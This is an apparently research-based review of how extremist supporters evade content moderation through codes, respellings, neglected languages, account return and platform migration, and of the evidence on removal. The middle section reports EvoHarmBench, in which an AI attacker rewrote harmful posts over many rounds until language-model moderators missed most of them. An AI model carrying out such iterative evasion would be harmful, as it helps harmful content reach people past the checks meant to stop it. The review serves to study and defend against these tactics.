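If a code's weakness is that outsiders can learn it, it matters how quickly software can do so. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19.4 million posts from two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. A statistical method picked out 3,050 words from each forum that might be in-group language. Experts on the two communities then checked every word and accepted 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

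The researchers first tested how well seven language models could tell in-group words from ordinary ones. They scored the models with F1, which is high only when both precision (the share of flagged words that are in-group language) and recall (the share of in-group words that the model finds) are high. The best model scored 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Incels was easier partly because its users build hundreds of words from the same few parts. Without those words, the Incels score fell to 71.0%.

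How well a model could explain a word depended heavily on context. Given only the word and a definition of in-group language, it correctly explained 44.7% of the Incels terms. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, it got 90.3% right. On Stormfront terms it reached 73.5%, with most of the improvement coming from the first example post. Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader often can't guess from the surrounding sentence.

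These results roughly quantify the trade-off between secrecy and audience. A code that thousands of people use in public will quickly produce ten example posts, and for many terms ten are enough for a model to explain the meaning. But in this test the models were told which word to explain. A platform has to notice the word first, and the models were much worse at that. Example posts did not solve this problem, because they made most models flag more innocent words along with the coded ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. De Kock and colleagues also point out that Incels users seem to care more about showing that they belong than about hiding what they mean, so a code designed to mislead outsiders should be harder to decode.

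Training on extremist text also helped, but less. De Kock and colleagues further trained a smaller model on about 18 million of the forum posts by hiding words and having it predict them. They then trained it to grade a separate set of posts, mostly jihadist and far-right, by how radical they were. Its average F1 across the grades rose from 56.4% to 60.0%. The biggest gain, 5.2 points, came from a version further trained on only the Incels posts and also taught to identify a post's ideology. Extremist movements apparently share enough habits of language that training on one movement's posts can help detect another's. Even so, the best version scored only about 62%, which is far too low for a platform to delete posts without human review.

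Disguised spelling seems easier to detect, since the original word is still there. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, first found that existing filters were weak. TikTok returned no results for several blocked search terms, but respelled versions brought up videos, some with millions of views. The researchers then wrote a program that disguises words in many ways, used it to produce training examples in five European languages, and trained a model to spot the disguised words. The model achieved an F1 of about 0.88, the score a detector would get if, for example, 90% of the words it flagged were disguised and it found 86% of all disguised words.

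The model did well on disguises generated by the researchers' own program, but people can invent others. It also can't determine why someone disguised a word, and gamers have used such spellings as slang for decades. A promising detector in the laboratory did not solve the problem in practice. ISD urged platforms in 2022 to get better at recognising broken-up text and was still giving the same advice in 2026.

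### When the writer can try again

All of these tests used a fixed set of examples, but a real poster whose message disappears can reword it and try again. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewording in *EvoHarmBench*. They started with 5,002 disguised posts from Chinese platforms that moderation had missed until users reported them. Seven leading language models acting as moderators missed an average of 38.4% of these posts when shown them unchanged.

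In a further test, another AI system played an adaptive attacker. It rewrote groups of similar posts, saw which ones the moderator had blocked, and revised its approach over twelve rounds. A rewritten post counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and a separate check found its harmful meaning still recognisable. The seven moderators had miss rates between 31.7% and 43.3% on the fixed test. Against the adaptive attacker, their miss rates rose to between 73.0% and 88.8%, with an average of 80.3%. Most of the increase came in the early rounds.

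Jian and colleagues gave three small models extra training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation service, but it hardly helped. One model's miss rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, while the other two got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that training on old examples does little to prepare a moderator for someone who keeps changing the wording. The gains in the *IYKYK* experiments were measured on a fixed test, so they may also shrink against a writer who responds to being blocked.

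The rewritten posts were meant to be readable by ordinary people without a secret key. Human annotators checked 438 that had passed moderation and found that 81% still conveyed the harmful meaning. An emoji code depends on insiders knowing something that outsiders don't, but a respelling or pun only has to be easier for people to read than for software, so its author doesn't have to give up a wider audience to avoid detection. This evidence suggests that leading models in 2026 couldn't read such disguises as well as people could, but the protection will last only until they can.

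The 80.3% figure is still weak evidence of how often an extremist would succeed. The posts were about gambling, pornography, spam, advertising and abuse, with no category for extremism. The attacking system also received the moderator's reasons for each decision, whereas a person on a real platform usually learns only that a post was removed. The test included no posts that should have been allowed, so a moderator that blocked everything would have had a perfect score.

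The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Against one moderator, the standard rewriting system succeeded 73.0% of the time. A different rewriting model managed 39.9%, barely more than the 37.1% of posts that this moderator missed without any rewriting. A third managed only 12.3%, mainly because it refused most requests or made the posts harmless. Repeated attempts are therefore dangerous mostly when the person or model doing the rewording is good at it and willing to do it. But successful rewrites could be reused, since about half of those the system developed against one moderator also got past another it had never tried.

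### Languages that moderators do not cover

Extremists may not need to disguise their posts if they write in a language that a platform neglects. On TikTok, ISD found four linked accounts that published Islamic State material in Kurdish, including the group's official newsletter, and concluded that they had apparently survived because they used Kurdish rather than Arabic or English. On Facebook, an account in Bengali with more than 13,000 followers posted eight clips from official Islamic State videos and drew 359,000 views in a month. Bengali accounts had the highest engagement of any that ISD found posting unaltered official videos on Facebook.

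Keyword lists, classifiers and human review all work less well in neglected languages. Someone has to compile a keyword list for each language, and a classifier needs labelled examples, which are scarce when few moderators can read the posts. Reviewers who don't know the language can't judge doubtful cases either. Training in one language carries over only partly to another. De Kock and colleagues' specially trained model improved less on French posts than on English ones, because nearly all the forum posts it had learned from were in English. French is among the world's best-resourced languages, so the loss for Kurdish could well be greater.

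Propagandists who post in a language that a platform moderates poorly don't need to teach their followers a code, and a newcomer can understand the first post. The audience is limited to people who know the language, but Bengali has more than 200 million speakers. A code can stop working once someone reveals it, but publicity alone doesn't close a moderation gap that comes from a company's spending decisions.

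But language can't fully explain the Bengali videos. A perceptual hash works the same way whatever language the caption is in, so an unaltered official video should have matched if Facebook had its hash. Either the hash was missing, the clips were too short or too different to match, or Facebook did not act on the match. ISD did not compare removal rates between languages, and the high view counts may partly reflect the number of Bengali speakers on Facebook. Meta's planned move to AI systems that cover more languages should narrow the gap if those systems can tell propaganda from news in Kurdish and Bengali.

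## Where do groups go when their accounts are removed?

Disguising a post no longer helps once a platform removes the account that posted it. The owner can then open or take over another account on the same platform (account return) or lead followers to another service (platform migration). Many groups do both at once and use their remaining accounts to tell followers where to find the others.

Groups have to prepare before their accounts are removed, because afterward they can't use those accounts to tell followers where to go. Supporters open backup accounts and advertise them while the main account is still up. They also run mirrored channels that carry the same posts, so a follower who subscribes to two of them loses nothing when one closes. Taking over a stranger's account is more trouble, but software that treats new accounts as a warning sign is less likely to notice an older account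 with a posting history.

On Telegram, Islamic State supporters now treat the loss of a channel as routine. Macdonald, Rees and Joost S. (2022), in *Remove, Impede, Disrupt, Redirect*, followed 13 public channels there for 45 days in 2021. Seven had closed by 21 September, five of them within a week of opening. Software ran at least six of the 13. One of these automated channels lasted five days and published 2,331 posts, almost half of them with links to other sites. Across all 13 channels, posts with links had ten each on average, mostly to file-sharing sites. A follower who had seen one such post could therefore still reach the material after the channel and several of the copies had gone. Some channels lasted much longer, including one posing as a news outlet that was 244 days old and still open at the end of the 45 days.

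### Europol's actions on Telegram

By 2020 Telegram was the central meeting place for both jihadists and the far right, according to GNET's *Migration Moments* (2020). Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated two campaigns against jihadist channels there, in October 2018 and November 2019. Europol can report such material to a company but cannot make the company delete it. The company decides whether the material breaks its rules.

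*How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021) measured what followed the Telegram disruption, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. ICSR, a research centre at King's College London, produced the study, and CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, first published it.

| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
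| Average lifespan of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |
| Posting across the whole network | Modest effect | Large and lasting fall |
| Links to other platforms | Rose | Fell |

Supporters tried much harder to return after the 2019 action. Multiplying the averages gives an estimated total of roughly 80,000 posts from the 105 new channels, compared with fewer than 20,000 from the 12 new channels in 2018. ICSR still judges the 2019 action far more effective, because the new channels did not make up for what the network had lost and activity remained low when the study ended.

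ICSR attributes the short lifespans to sustained pressure. After the 2018 action, a replacement channel stayed up for most of a year, so its owners rarely had to rebuild their audience. After the 2019 action, they had to rebuild it every two weeks, losing some followers with each move. If 80% of subscribers found the next channel each time, then after a year, or 26 closures, the owners would have 0.3% of their original audience left, plus any new subscribers.

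Besides persistence, the two actions differed in targeting and police work. Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019) argues that earlier removals had reached only the outer channels and left the core of the network intact. A Europol official told CTC, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, that Europol had worked with Telegram to map the core distributors before the 2019 action. Investigators also seized servers that the Islamic State's propagandists had used, and police in Spain arrested a suspected distributor. The official added that the group's brand suffered because nobody could be sure who was behind the new channels. Europol has an interest in presenting its operation as a success, but ICSR also recommends combining takedowns with police work. Since better targeting, arrests and persistence came together, the study can't show how much persistence achieved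 by itself.

A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out causes other than moderation. The Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019 and its leader that October, so its supporters might have posted less anyway. A comparison with similar channels that the action had left alone would have helped separate these effects.

The data also cover only what researchers could find on Telegram, where a supporter who moved to a private group would look the same as one who had given up. Some supporters did move, and ICSR saw them experiment with Twitter and with smaller services such as TamTam, Hoop Messenger and Rocket.Chat. They were reluctant to give up Telegram, though. *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* (Gluck, February 2020) suggested that the group's next digital home might be Telegram again.

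### When a whole community loses its home

Researchers have studied removal in more detail in non-terrorist communities with a record of hate or harassment. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed the pro-Trump community r/The_Donald and the misogynist community r/Incels from the discussion site Reddit to websites of their own. It compared the 120 days before Reddit acted against each community with the 120 days after. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) looked instead at people who stayed on Reddit after it banned about 2,000 communities in June 2020. It compared what 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular banned communities wrote elsewhere on the site in the seven months before and after the ban.

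*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examined an attempt to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline in late 2022, when a series of internet companies withdrew their services from it. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six operations in which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations, and measured how the organisations' remaining audience behaved. Thomas and Wahedi both worked for Meta, which had carried out the removals. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) studied Voat, an imitation of Reddit with few rules that many people moved to after Reddit's bans.

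Most of these studies measure toxicity, a classifier's estimate of how likely a comment is to be abusive or hateful. Toxicity is a poor measure of extremism because a politely worded argument for violence may get a low score.

| Study | Event | Activity and audience | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | r/The_Donald moves to its own site | People posting: 80,002 before, 38,510 after | Rose |
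| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | r/Incels moves to its own site | People posting: 18,088 before, 2,270 after | No significant change |
| Cima and colleagues | Reddit bans about 2,000 communities | 15.6% of regular members left Reddit | Fell 6.6% on average among those who stayed |
| Vu and colleagues | Companies drop Kiwi Farms | Posts, active users and visits about halved | Rose briefly, mainly among newcomers |
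| Thomas and Wahedi | Facebook removes members of hate organisations | Audience engaged less within the network | Audience saw and posted less hate |
| Tomašević and colleagues | Voat receives people after four Reddit bans | Peaked in July 2015, then fell by more than 70% | Doubled in general-interest communities |

The number of people fell much further than the number of posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that daily posts immediately dropped by 55% of the earlier average for r/The_Donald and by 73% for r/Incels. Activity then grew on both new sites. Over the full 120 days, total posts in their data are only about 10% lower for r/The_Donald and about 15% higher for r/Incels. These totals include a few days of spam or missing data that the estimates leave out, but they show that a much smaller group can soon write almost as much as before.

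The members who moved were already unusually active before the ban, and the ban did not spur them to post more. The researchers found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both r/The_Donald and its new site. On Reddit, these people had written an average of 127 posts each, compared with 37 for all members. After the move, a typical member of this group posted about 40% less. The members the community lost were the casual ones. Kiwi Farms also lost 87% of its casual users but only half of its core members. Before the disruption, that core had made up 9% of users and written 80% of the posts.

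For recruitment, the number of newcomers matters more than the number of posts. According to the trend lines in the Reddit study, the r/Incels community gained about 225 newcomers a day just before the ban and about 10 a day just after it. For the r/The_Donald community, the number fell from about 215 to 137. People browsing Reddit could come across either community by chance, but they had to know about a separate website to visit it.

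Preparation may explain why r/The_Donald did better than r/Incels. Its moderators built their backup site in 2019, after Reddit had hidden the community from its search results, and advertised it in pinned posts for months. A leading member of r/Incels created the new site only after the ban. The new r/The_Donald site had almost half as many people posting as the old community, while the new r/Incels site had an eighth as many. The two communities differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that preparation made the difference, but Voat's history fits that explanation. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) points out that Voat had hardly any community of its own when Reddit banned a group that mocked fat people in 2015. By the time Reddit banned communities devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory in 2018, several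 QAnon groups were already on Voat.

Sometimes removal attracts newcomers. When Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, dropped Kiwi Farms on 3 September 2022, worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits doubled for a few days. Nearly 1,500 new people posted on the forum in the following months. Its members moved to Telegram whenever the site was down, and went back when its owner got it running again through other providers. Meanwhile, supporters of the campaign against the forum went from nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day to fewer than 100 a day within weeks. Vu and colleagues conclude that efforts to take a forum offline are unlikely to work well unless the people who maintain it are stopped, for example by arrest. That is consistent with the 2019 action on Telegram, when police pursued distributors as well as their channels.

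After companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, in January 2021, its users spent more time on other fringe platforms. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* found no significant fall in their total activity on such platforms. The study measured what people read as well as what they posted, so it could detect activity that a count of posts would miss. Parler's users had also already found one fringe platform, and similar ones were open to them. Removing a group from Reddit or Facebook cuts it off from millions of people who were not looking for it, while closing a fringe platform cuts it off from far fewer.

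### Why a smaller group can look more extreme

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* noted in 2025 that researchers still disagree about whether removal works. Much of the disagreement comes from treating reach and toxicity as a single outcome. A ban can shrink a community and raise its average toxicity, even if nobody in it changes, because the less toxic members leave.

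Cima and colleagues found that regular members who left Reddit after its 2020 ban had a median toxicity score of 0.153 before the ban, compared with 0.137 for those who stayed. Their departure made Reddit slightly less toxic, and any platform they joined probably got some of Reddit's more hostile users. The researchers couldn't track users after they left, so nobody knows how many moved to other platforms.

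Among r/The_Donald members whom the researchers could identify on both sites, the share of toxic posts rose by about a third after they moved. The ban may have embittered them, or they may have been posting what Reddit's moderators would have deleted. The equivalent change among r/Incels members was small enough to be chance. At Kiwi Farms, newcomers were the most hostile. Their toxicity scores more than doubled in their first two weeks, then fell to the level of older members.

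Cima and colleagues also found a resentful minority, about 5% of the people who stayed on Reddit, whose toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1, which is over 70% of the typical score before the ban. Large increases far outweighed large decreases, partly because someone who starts at 0.137 can fall by no more than 0.137 but can rise by more than 0.8. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have become more hostile that year without any ban.

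Removing groups from one platform may harm other platforms. Tomašević and colleagues examined Voat communities about harmless subjects such as games and funny pictures. Average toxicity in these communities rose from 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, while it stayed level in Reddit's equivalent of the largest one. Newcomers made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, but few became central members and they mostly talked to one another. By the time later arrivals began to mix with established members, hostility was normal. The researchers could not tell which newcomers had come from banned communities, and Voat's lax rules might have had a similar effect without those users.

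If a community posts half as much and each post is 10% more likely to be toxic, it produces 45% fewer toxic posts, and far fewer strangers see them. That is an improvement for most purposes, but it may not be if the danger comes from a handful of committed people who now hear only from each other. None of these studies measured violence or harassment offline, so they can't show which effect matters more.

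### Private servers and encrypted apps

Jihadist strategists expected to lose their accounts. In 2013 one warned supporters that they would always be "mere guests" on social media and should keep bases of their own. The Islamic State's current base runs on Rocket.Chat, open-source workplace software that anyone can install on their own server. No company moderates such a server, so the authorities would have to find the machine or persuade the firm that hosts it to act. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight AI model can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded.

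Bolpagni and Fisher (2026), in *‘Navigating Beyond the Digital Safe Haven’*, analysed every link that users posted on this server between December 2018 and October 2024. The server had been running for almost a year before Europol's larger action, so supporters had somewhere to go. It has stayed online with only brief interruptions, but it is hard to find, strictly limits who can join and is awkward for people without technical skills. Users complain that it lacks Telegram's tools for reaching the public. In almost six years, 678 users posted links, though others may only have read. By comparison, at least 46,000 Twitter accounts openly supported the Islamic State in late 2014, according to an estimate that Macdonald, Rees and Joost S. cite.

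Even on their own server, supporters kept linking to Telegram. About 12,800 of the 90,000 links led there, more than to any other outside service. Telegram says it removed 208,689 channels and bots for sharing Islamic State material between August 2024 and June 2025, and the rate of removal rose by about 240% over that period. These figures suggest tougher enforcement, but also that many supporters returned after being removed, since Telegram could not keep removing so many channels unless people kept opening new ones.

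Some far-right groups made a similar move when they expected Telegram to become stricter. ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* describes a group that gives neo-Nazis security advice and had more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers. In September 2024 it began moving to SimpleX, an encrypted messaging app that people can use anonymously. The group told followers that the app was less smooth than Telegram but far more private. When ISD wrote, the group had almost 1,000 subscribers there, though this was an early count and people could follow the group on both services. An earlier attempt by neo-Nazis and Islamic State supporters to settle on TamTam had failed.

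With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, so the company that runs the service can't compare videos with its list of hashes or score messages with a classifier. Telegram's public channels don't have this protection, which is why Telegram can find and remove them. A small group can also vet each newcomer, and fewer people know enough to give away its codes and plans.

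The same features make it hard to recruit. A private server has no feed that recommends propaganda to strangers, and vetting turns away curious people as well as spies. Private servers can't reach the kind of audience that Islamic State videos have reached on TikTok. Bolpagni and Fisher think the obstacles on Rocket.Chat are probably deliberate, because the server is meant for committed supporters and other platforms are for outreach.

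Events on UpScrolled in early 2026 show how extremist groups use private and public services together. UpScrolled is a social network that launched in June 2025, promises not to censor its users and had more than a million users by January 2026. *No shadowbans. No algorithmic games* (Ristuccia, 2026) reports that Islamic State supporters first discussed UpScrolled on Element, an encrypted messaging app that has become one of their main bases. Some doubted that UpScrolled was secure. One of the media outlets that give supporters technical advice pointed out that nobody had audited UpScrolled and predicted that it would remove Islamic State material.

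Supporters joined UpScrolled anyway, and researchers identified at least 120 accounts that spread the group's propaganda, including official videos and its weekly newsletter. They found some of the material by searching for the names of the group and its media outlets, because many users had labelled their posts with plain hashtags in English and Arabic. The platform was new and had little moderation, so supporters did not need emoji codes or scribbled-over logos. Some profiles also linked to accounts on TikTok, Telegram and Facebook, so people who found the group on UpScrolled could follow it back to the larger platforms.

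### What investigators lose

Each move to a private service also makes a group harder to watch. According to Online Jihad, the early removals on Telegram mainly inconvenienced commentators, who had only ever had access to the outer channels. Academic researchers face similar limits. The study of 13 Telegram channels in 2021 excluded any that required contact with an administrator, for ethical reasons among others. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that had moved to public websites, partly because studying private channels would have raised further technical and ethical problems. The best evidence on migration therefore comes from groups that stayed visible, and may not apply to groups that went private.

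Researchers can also miss a group that spreads its activity over several services. GNET's *Posts tagged with ‘Telegram’* includes a November 2026 article about Indonesia that warns of a blind spot when researchers examine one platform at a time. It also includes an October article about violent extremists who are moving their know-how from Telegram to the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't open.

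The Europol official who spoke to CTC was more hopeful, and said that disruption gives investigators new leads because people who have lost their channels have to contact one another again and may make mistakes when they do. Outsiders can also sometimes get into private servers. Bolpagni and Fisher's fellow researchers gained access to the Islamic State's Rocket.Chat server in 2018 and were still observing it seven years later. But they had to work covertly and monitor it daily, which few teams could do for every small service that a group might try.

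## How do groups learn what gets through, and how often do they need something new?

Supporters learn by trial and error what a platform will remove. Outsiders rarely see this process because they mostly find posts that stayed up. *The Propaganda Pipeline* (Ayad, 2020) comes closest to showing it. The study followed a network of 288 Facebook accounts that supported the Islamic State, from 7 April to 3 July 2020. Ayad found them by starting from links on Twitter and then checking the friends and followers of each account he reached. A single user seemed to control 90 of the accounts.

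On 29 April that year, the Islamic State's branch in Yemen released a 52-minute video. By 1 May, one of the network's accounts had posted a version with a harmless introduction and a symbol covering the logo. The account's owner told followers that this was a new upload because the previous one was gone. The release, removal and disguised replacement all happened within two days.

Learning from the results is harder than this example implies. During the study, Facebook removed 62 of the 90 core accounts but left 28 that Ayad describes as identical. If only some of a set of identical accounts are removed, their owner can't tell why the others stayed up, and may credit a disguise that made no difference. Ayad believes that masked videos and broken-up words lasted longer than undisguised posts. He reports that 50 of the network's videos survived for a month, but gives no comparable figure for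 undisguised posts. Meanwhile, accounts in Indonesian, Albanian and Amharic linked to the network posted official material without disguise.

Supporters also copy one another. Anyone who watches a video with a symbol over the logo can see how its owner disguised it. Ayad found this trick throughout the network, although nobody seemed to be teaching it. Onlookers can't see how someone took over a stranger's account, so supporters made tutorials about that. One three-and-a-half-hour tutorial had 333 views in less than eight hours. Two others, on a page that specialised in such lessons, had 1,823 views in six weeks. Those audiences were small, but one person could steal many accounts, and one supporter boasted of having 100.

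Supporters need hardly any skill to join what they call a raid, in which they flood an opponent's page with comments. In 2020, organisers posted the target, the aim and ready-made pictures, so the others only had to copy them. They also made a 15-minute video that analysed earlier raids, including one on Donald Trump's Facebook page. By 2026, according to ISD, one raiding group was publishing monthly figures on its attacks.

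Other groups specialise in giving advice, and Meta's platforms have hosted this advice as well as propaganda. *A decade after the 'Caliphate'* (Ayad, 2025) describes one group that used a public Facebook page and a private Facebook group to help supporters get around moderation and open more accounts. On Instagram, supporters explained how to automate the distribution of propaganda on Telegram.

A more technical manual appeared on 11 February 2026 in a pro-Islamic State channel on Rocket.Chat. *Operation Ghost Protocol* (Sangwan, 2026) describes it as a guide to making activity on Telegram harder to trace. It is more useful for hiding people from investigators than for getting a video past a filter. The manual's author assumes that Telegram may cooperate with the police and wants supporters to prepare before anyone acts against them. Sangwan notes that the techniques are not entirely new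 and expects few ordinary supporters to use them, because they require technical knowledge. The channel had more than 12,000 members, but nobody knows how many read the manual or followed it. A few skilled readers could still help others by setting up accounts for them or writing simpler guides.

### Encouragement from the leadership

The Islamic State's weekly newsletter, al-Naba, has mostly served to motivate supporters. After Europol acted against Telegram channels in November 2019, its editors assured supporters that their return was only "a matter of time" and would require far less from them than from their enemies. MEMRI, a US organisation that translates Middle Eastern media, published the editorial in English. ICSR measured a lasting fall in posting on Telegram, which contradicts the editors' confidence. But they had a reason to sound confident, because they believed their enemies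 were trying to demoralise supporters into giving up.

*Islamic State Editorial on Supporting Media* (2021), a translation of a later al-Naba editorial, has a similar message. The writers told supporters that their media work was an obligation, urged them to carry out more raids, and warned them against "lethargy, shortcoming or boredom", but gave no technical advice. Repeatedly rebuilding accounts is tedious, and supporters who see it as a religious duty will probably keep doing it for longer.

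The newsletter's editors also seem to follow research on their supporters. The 2021 editorial opens by discussing reports by "Crusader study centres". Ayad says that a week after ISD published his 2020 study, al-Naba ran a short article that corroborated his list of six tactics. Publishing such a list may warn supporters about what platforms will look for next. If that happened here, it made little difference, because supporters were still using all six in 2023.

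### Which tactics were new?

Ayad's studies from 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of the common description of moderation as an arms race, in which each new defence forces groups to invent new tactics. If that were right, the tactics of 2020 should have stopped working within a few years, and groups should have replaced them.

The six tactics of 2020 were taking over accounts, masking videos, sharing links in comments, raiding pages, hijacking popular hashtags and breaking up words. In 2023 Ayad added five that he called new: posing as independent news outlets, scribbling over logos, putting a video inside a picture, laying official audio over unrelated footage, and inventing new branding. But four of these closely resemble practices in his 2020 study. The network was already covering logos, making new videos out of official audio, and replacing the group's branding with its own.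 One of its associates ran a page that looked like a personal blog but carried the group's news bulletins.

| Tactic | In the 2020 study | In later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the group's logo | Symbols, blurring | Scribbles (2023), cropping (2025), blurring (2026) |
| Starting with harmless material | Documentary or news footage | Children's cartoons (2025), a still picture (2026) |
| Posing as a news source | Real broadcasters' logos, a blog-style page | Invented news outlets (2023, 2025, 2026) |
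| Breaking up words | Yes | Yes (2023, 2026) |
| Taking over accounts | Yes | Yes (2023, 2026) |
| Putting a video inside a picture | No | Yes (2023) |
| Using an emoji code | No | Yes (2023, 2026) |
| Using Facebook's "professional mode" | No | Yes (2025, 2026) |

Only the last three have no clear counterpart in the 2020 study, and one of them, professional mode, doesn't hide anything. It is a Facebook feature that gives users audience statistics and lets an unlimited number of people follow them. ISD called supporters' use of it "a new tactic" in 2026, although Ayad had described it a year earlier. By this count, supporters added two new kinds of disguise in about six years, along with many variations on old ones. Counting each variation separately would give a higher number.

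For the 2026 study, ISD's analysts examined 500 accounts, channels and websites over a month between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 350 were accounts on Facebook, 50 were on TikTok and 50 were on Instagram. Most of the rest were channels and groups on messaging apps. On Facebook, the analysts searched for simple keywords linked to the Islamic State, then looked at who else engaged with the accounts they found. ISD concluded that the "tactical toolbox" of the group's supporters was "unchanged but continues to succeed".

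For example, one video with a blurred logo had more than 77,000 views on Facebook. Another, which showed a still picture for three seconds before the propaganda began, had more than 111,000 views on Instagram. The Facebook network had used both tricks in 2020. Some accounts used no disguise, including one that posted a full-length video from the group's Mozambique branch with the logo visible.

These studies are better at showing that old methods survive than that new ones are rare. Analysts who search for known names and slogans will find supporters who use them and miss those who disguise them well enough. They also see few of the accounts that platforms removed quickly, so they can't work out how often a tactic fails. Nobody can confirm ISD's description of its 500 accounts, channels and websites as "broadly representative" without knowing what the rest look like. Since Ayad wrote all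 four studies, the comparison also depends on one researcher's view of what counts as new.

The 2020 study is unusual because Facebook supplied its own figures. The company told ISD that its counterterrorism systems had removed 250 of the 288 accounts without outside help and missed 30, which leaves eight unexplained. Facebook had therefore caught most of a network that looked resilient to the people watching it. The network lasted because its owner could replace accounts, and no disguise in the study protected most of them from removal.

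### What happens when enforcement weakens

If old methods work mainly where platforms make little effort to stop them, the same tactics should work better on some platforms than on others. In Ayad's 2025 study, Islamic State accounts on X typically lasted less than 72 hours, while Facebook was the slowest platform to remove the group's material, even though supporters could use the same disguises on both. But the sample included only ten accounts on X, and Ayad doesn't give an average lifespan for the 300 on Facebook.

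A second researcher found even weaker enforcement on Facebook a year later. McCafferty (2026), in *Forgetting the basics*, identified 158 accounts in January 2026 that regularly posted Islamic State propaganda. Together they had 375,788 followers, probably counting some people more than once. Forty-eight had profile pictures showing the group's flag, its seal or a similar sign of support. Most of the accounts made little effort to avoid moderation, and all 158 were still active in March.

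In 2020, Facebook removed more than two-thirds of the core network in 87 days. At that rate, it would have removed more than half of the accounts McCafferty studied within two months. The comparison is rough because the accounts in the 2020 network shared a profile picture and a biography, which should have made them easier to catch as a group. Accounts as open as the ones McCafferty studied are also the easiest for a researcher to find, so they don't show how many supporters still disguise their posts. But they show that many accounts could operate without disguising theirs.

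McCafferty blames what he calls a tech backslide. In his account, the big platforms removed Islamic State material only sporadically in 2014 and 2015, then made a sustained effort from 2016 that drove the group to Telegram. Companies have since lost staff and expertise, and they now do less to find such material themselves. This history does not fit the idea of an arms race well. Supporters mostly moved elsewhere when the platforms became strict, and when enforcement weakened they came back with material that the platforms should already have known.

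The best-documented retreat is Meta's. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that the company's filters had scanned for every kind of violation and would now focus on "illegal and high-severity violations", as Kayyali quotes him. Meta would act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. In the first quarter of 2025, the company removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million cases of bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

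Fewer removals don't necessarily mean that more harmful posts stayed up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while the amount of violating content stayed low and largely unchanged "for most problem areas". But AFP's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports that a watchdog found violent threats against US lawmakers had quadrupled after the change. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that Meta denies claims that its new policies led to more antisemitic posts.

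None of these figures measures terrorist propaganda, which Meta listed among the serious violations its filters would still target. 404 Media notes that the big platforms' rules on terrorism have not changed. If the retreat helped the Islamic State, it probably did so through weaker enforcement of those rules. Ayad told 404 Media that companies had cut their safety teams and given much of the work to outside firms whose staff may not recognise the group's material. Meta's decision to require more certainty before removing posts could also have let some propaganda through, if it applied to terrorist content.

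The retreat can't explain everything, because supporters were posting openly before it began. Ayad collected his 2025 sample between December 2024 and January 2025, just before and around the time of Zuckerberg's announcement. He found 300 Facebook accounts that promoted the group, and they often faced no moderation. ISD found 350 a year later, but that isn't evidence of growth, because it had decided in advance to stop at that number.

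ISD also reported in 2026 that supporters with a personal following, whom it calls influencers, were getting higher engagement than its analysts had recorded before. It said the cause was unclear and could be gaps in moderation, the way platforms work, or adjustments by the supporters themselves. However, *As platforms pull back moderation, Islamic State contents grows in reach* (2026), on ISD's own website, links the rise more firmly to cuts in moderation teams. It also states that evasion tactics did not change, which would rule out adjustments by the supporters as the cause.

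Facebook's professional mode, which lets strangers follow an account, is a reason not to rule out that explanation. ISD found 105 accounts that used it, and 96 of them had more than 338,000 followers in total. Most of McCafferty's accounts used it too. The feature could raise an account's views even if moderation stayed the same. But it would raise them more for accounts that last longer, so both causes may have worked together.

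The published numbers don't show how engagement changed, because ISD doesn't give average engagement for each year and its examples are hard to compare. In the 2025 study, the most popular Facebook page had about 20,000 views per video. In 2026, a Facebook outlet that ISD singled out had about 4,800, but it wasn't the largest in its sample, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

Follower counts can mislead too. One of the largest Telegram channels in the 2026 study had more than 286,000 subscribers, which ISD called "astronomical" for an outlet linked to the Islamic State. But the group's supporters had taken the channel over in October 2025 from someone who used it to document a married couple's life, and many subscribers had presumably joined for that.

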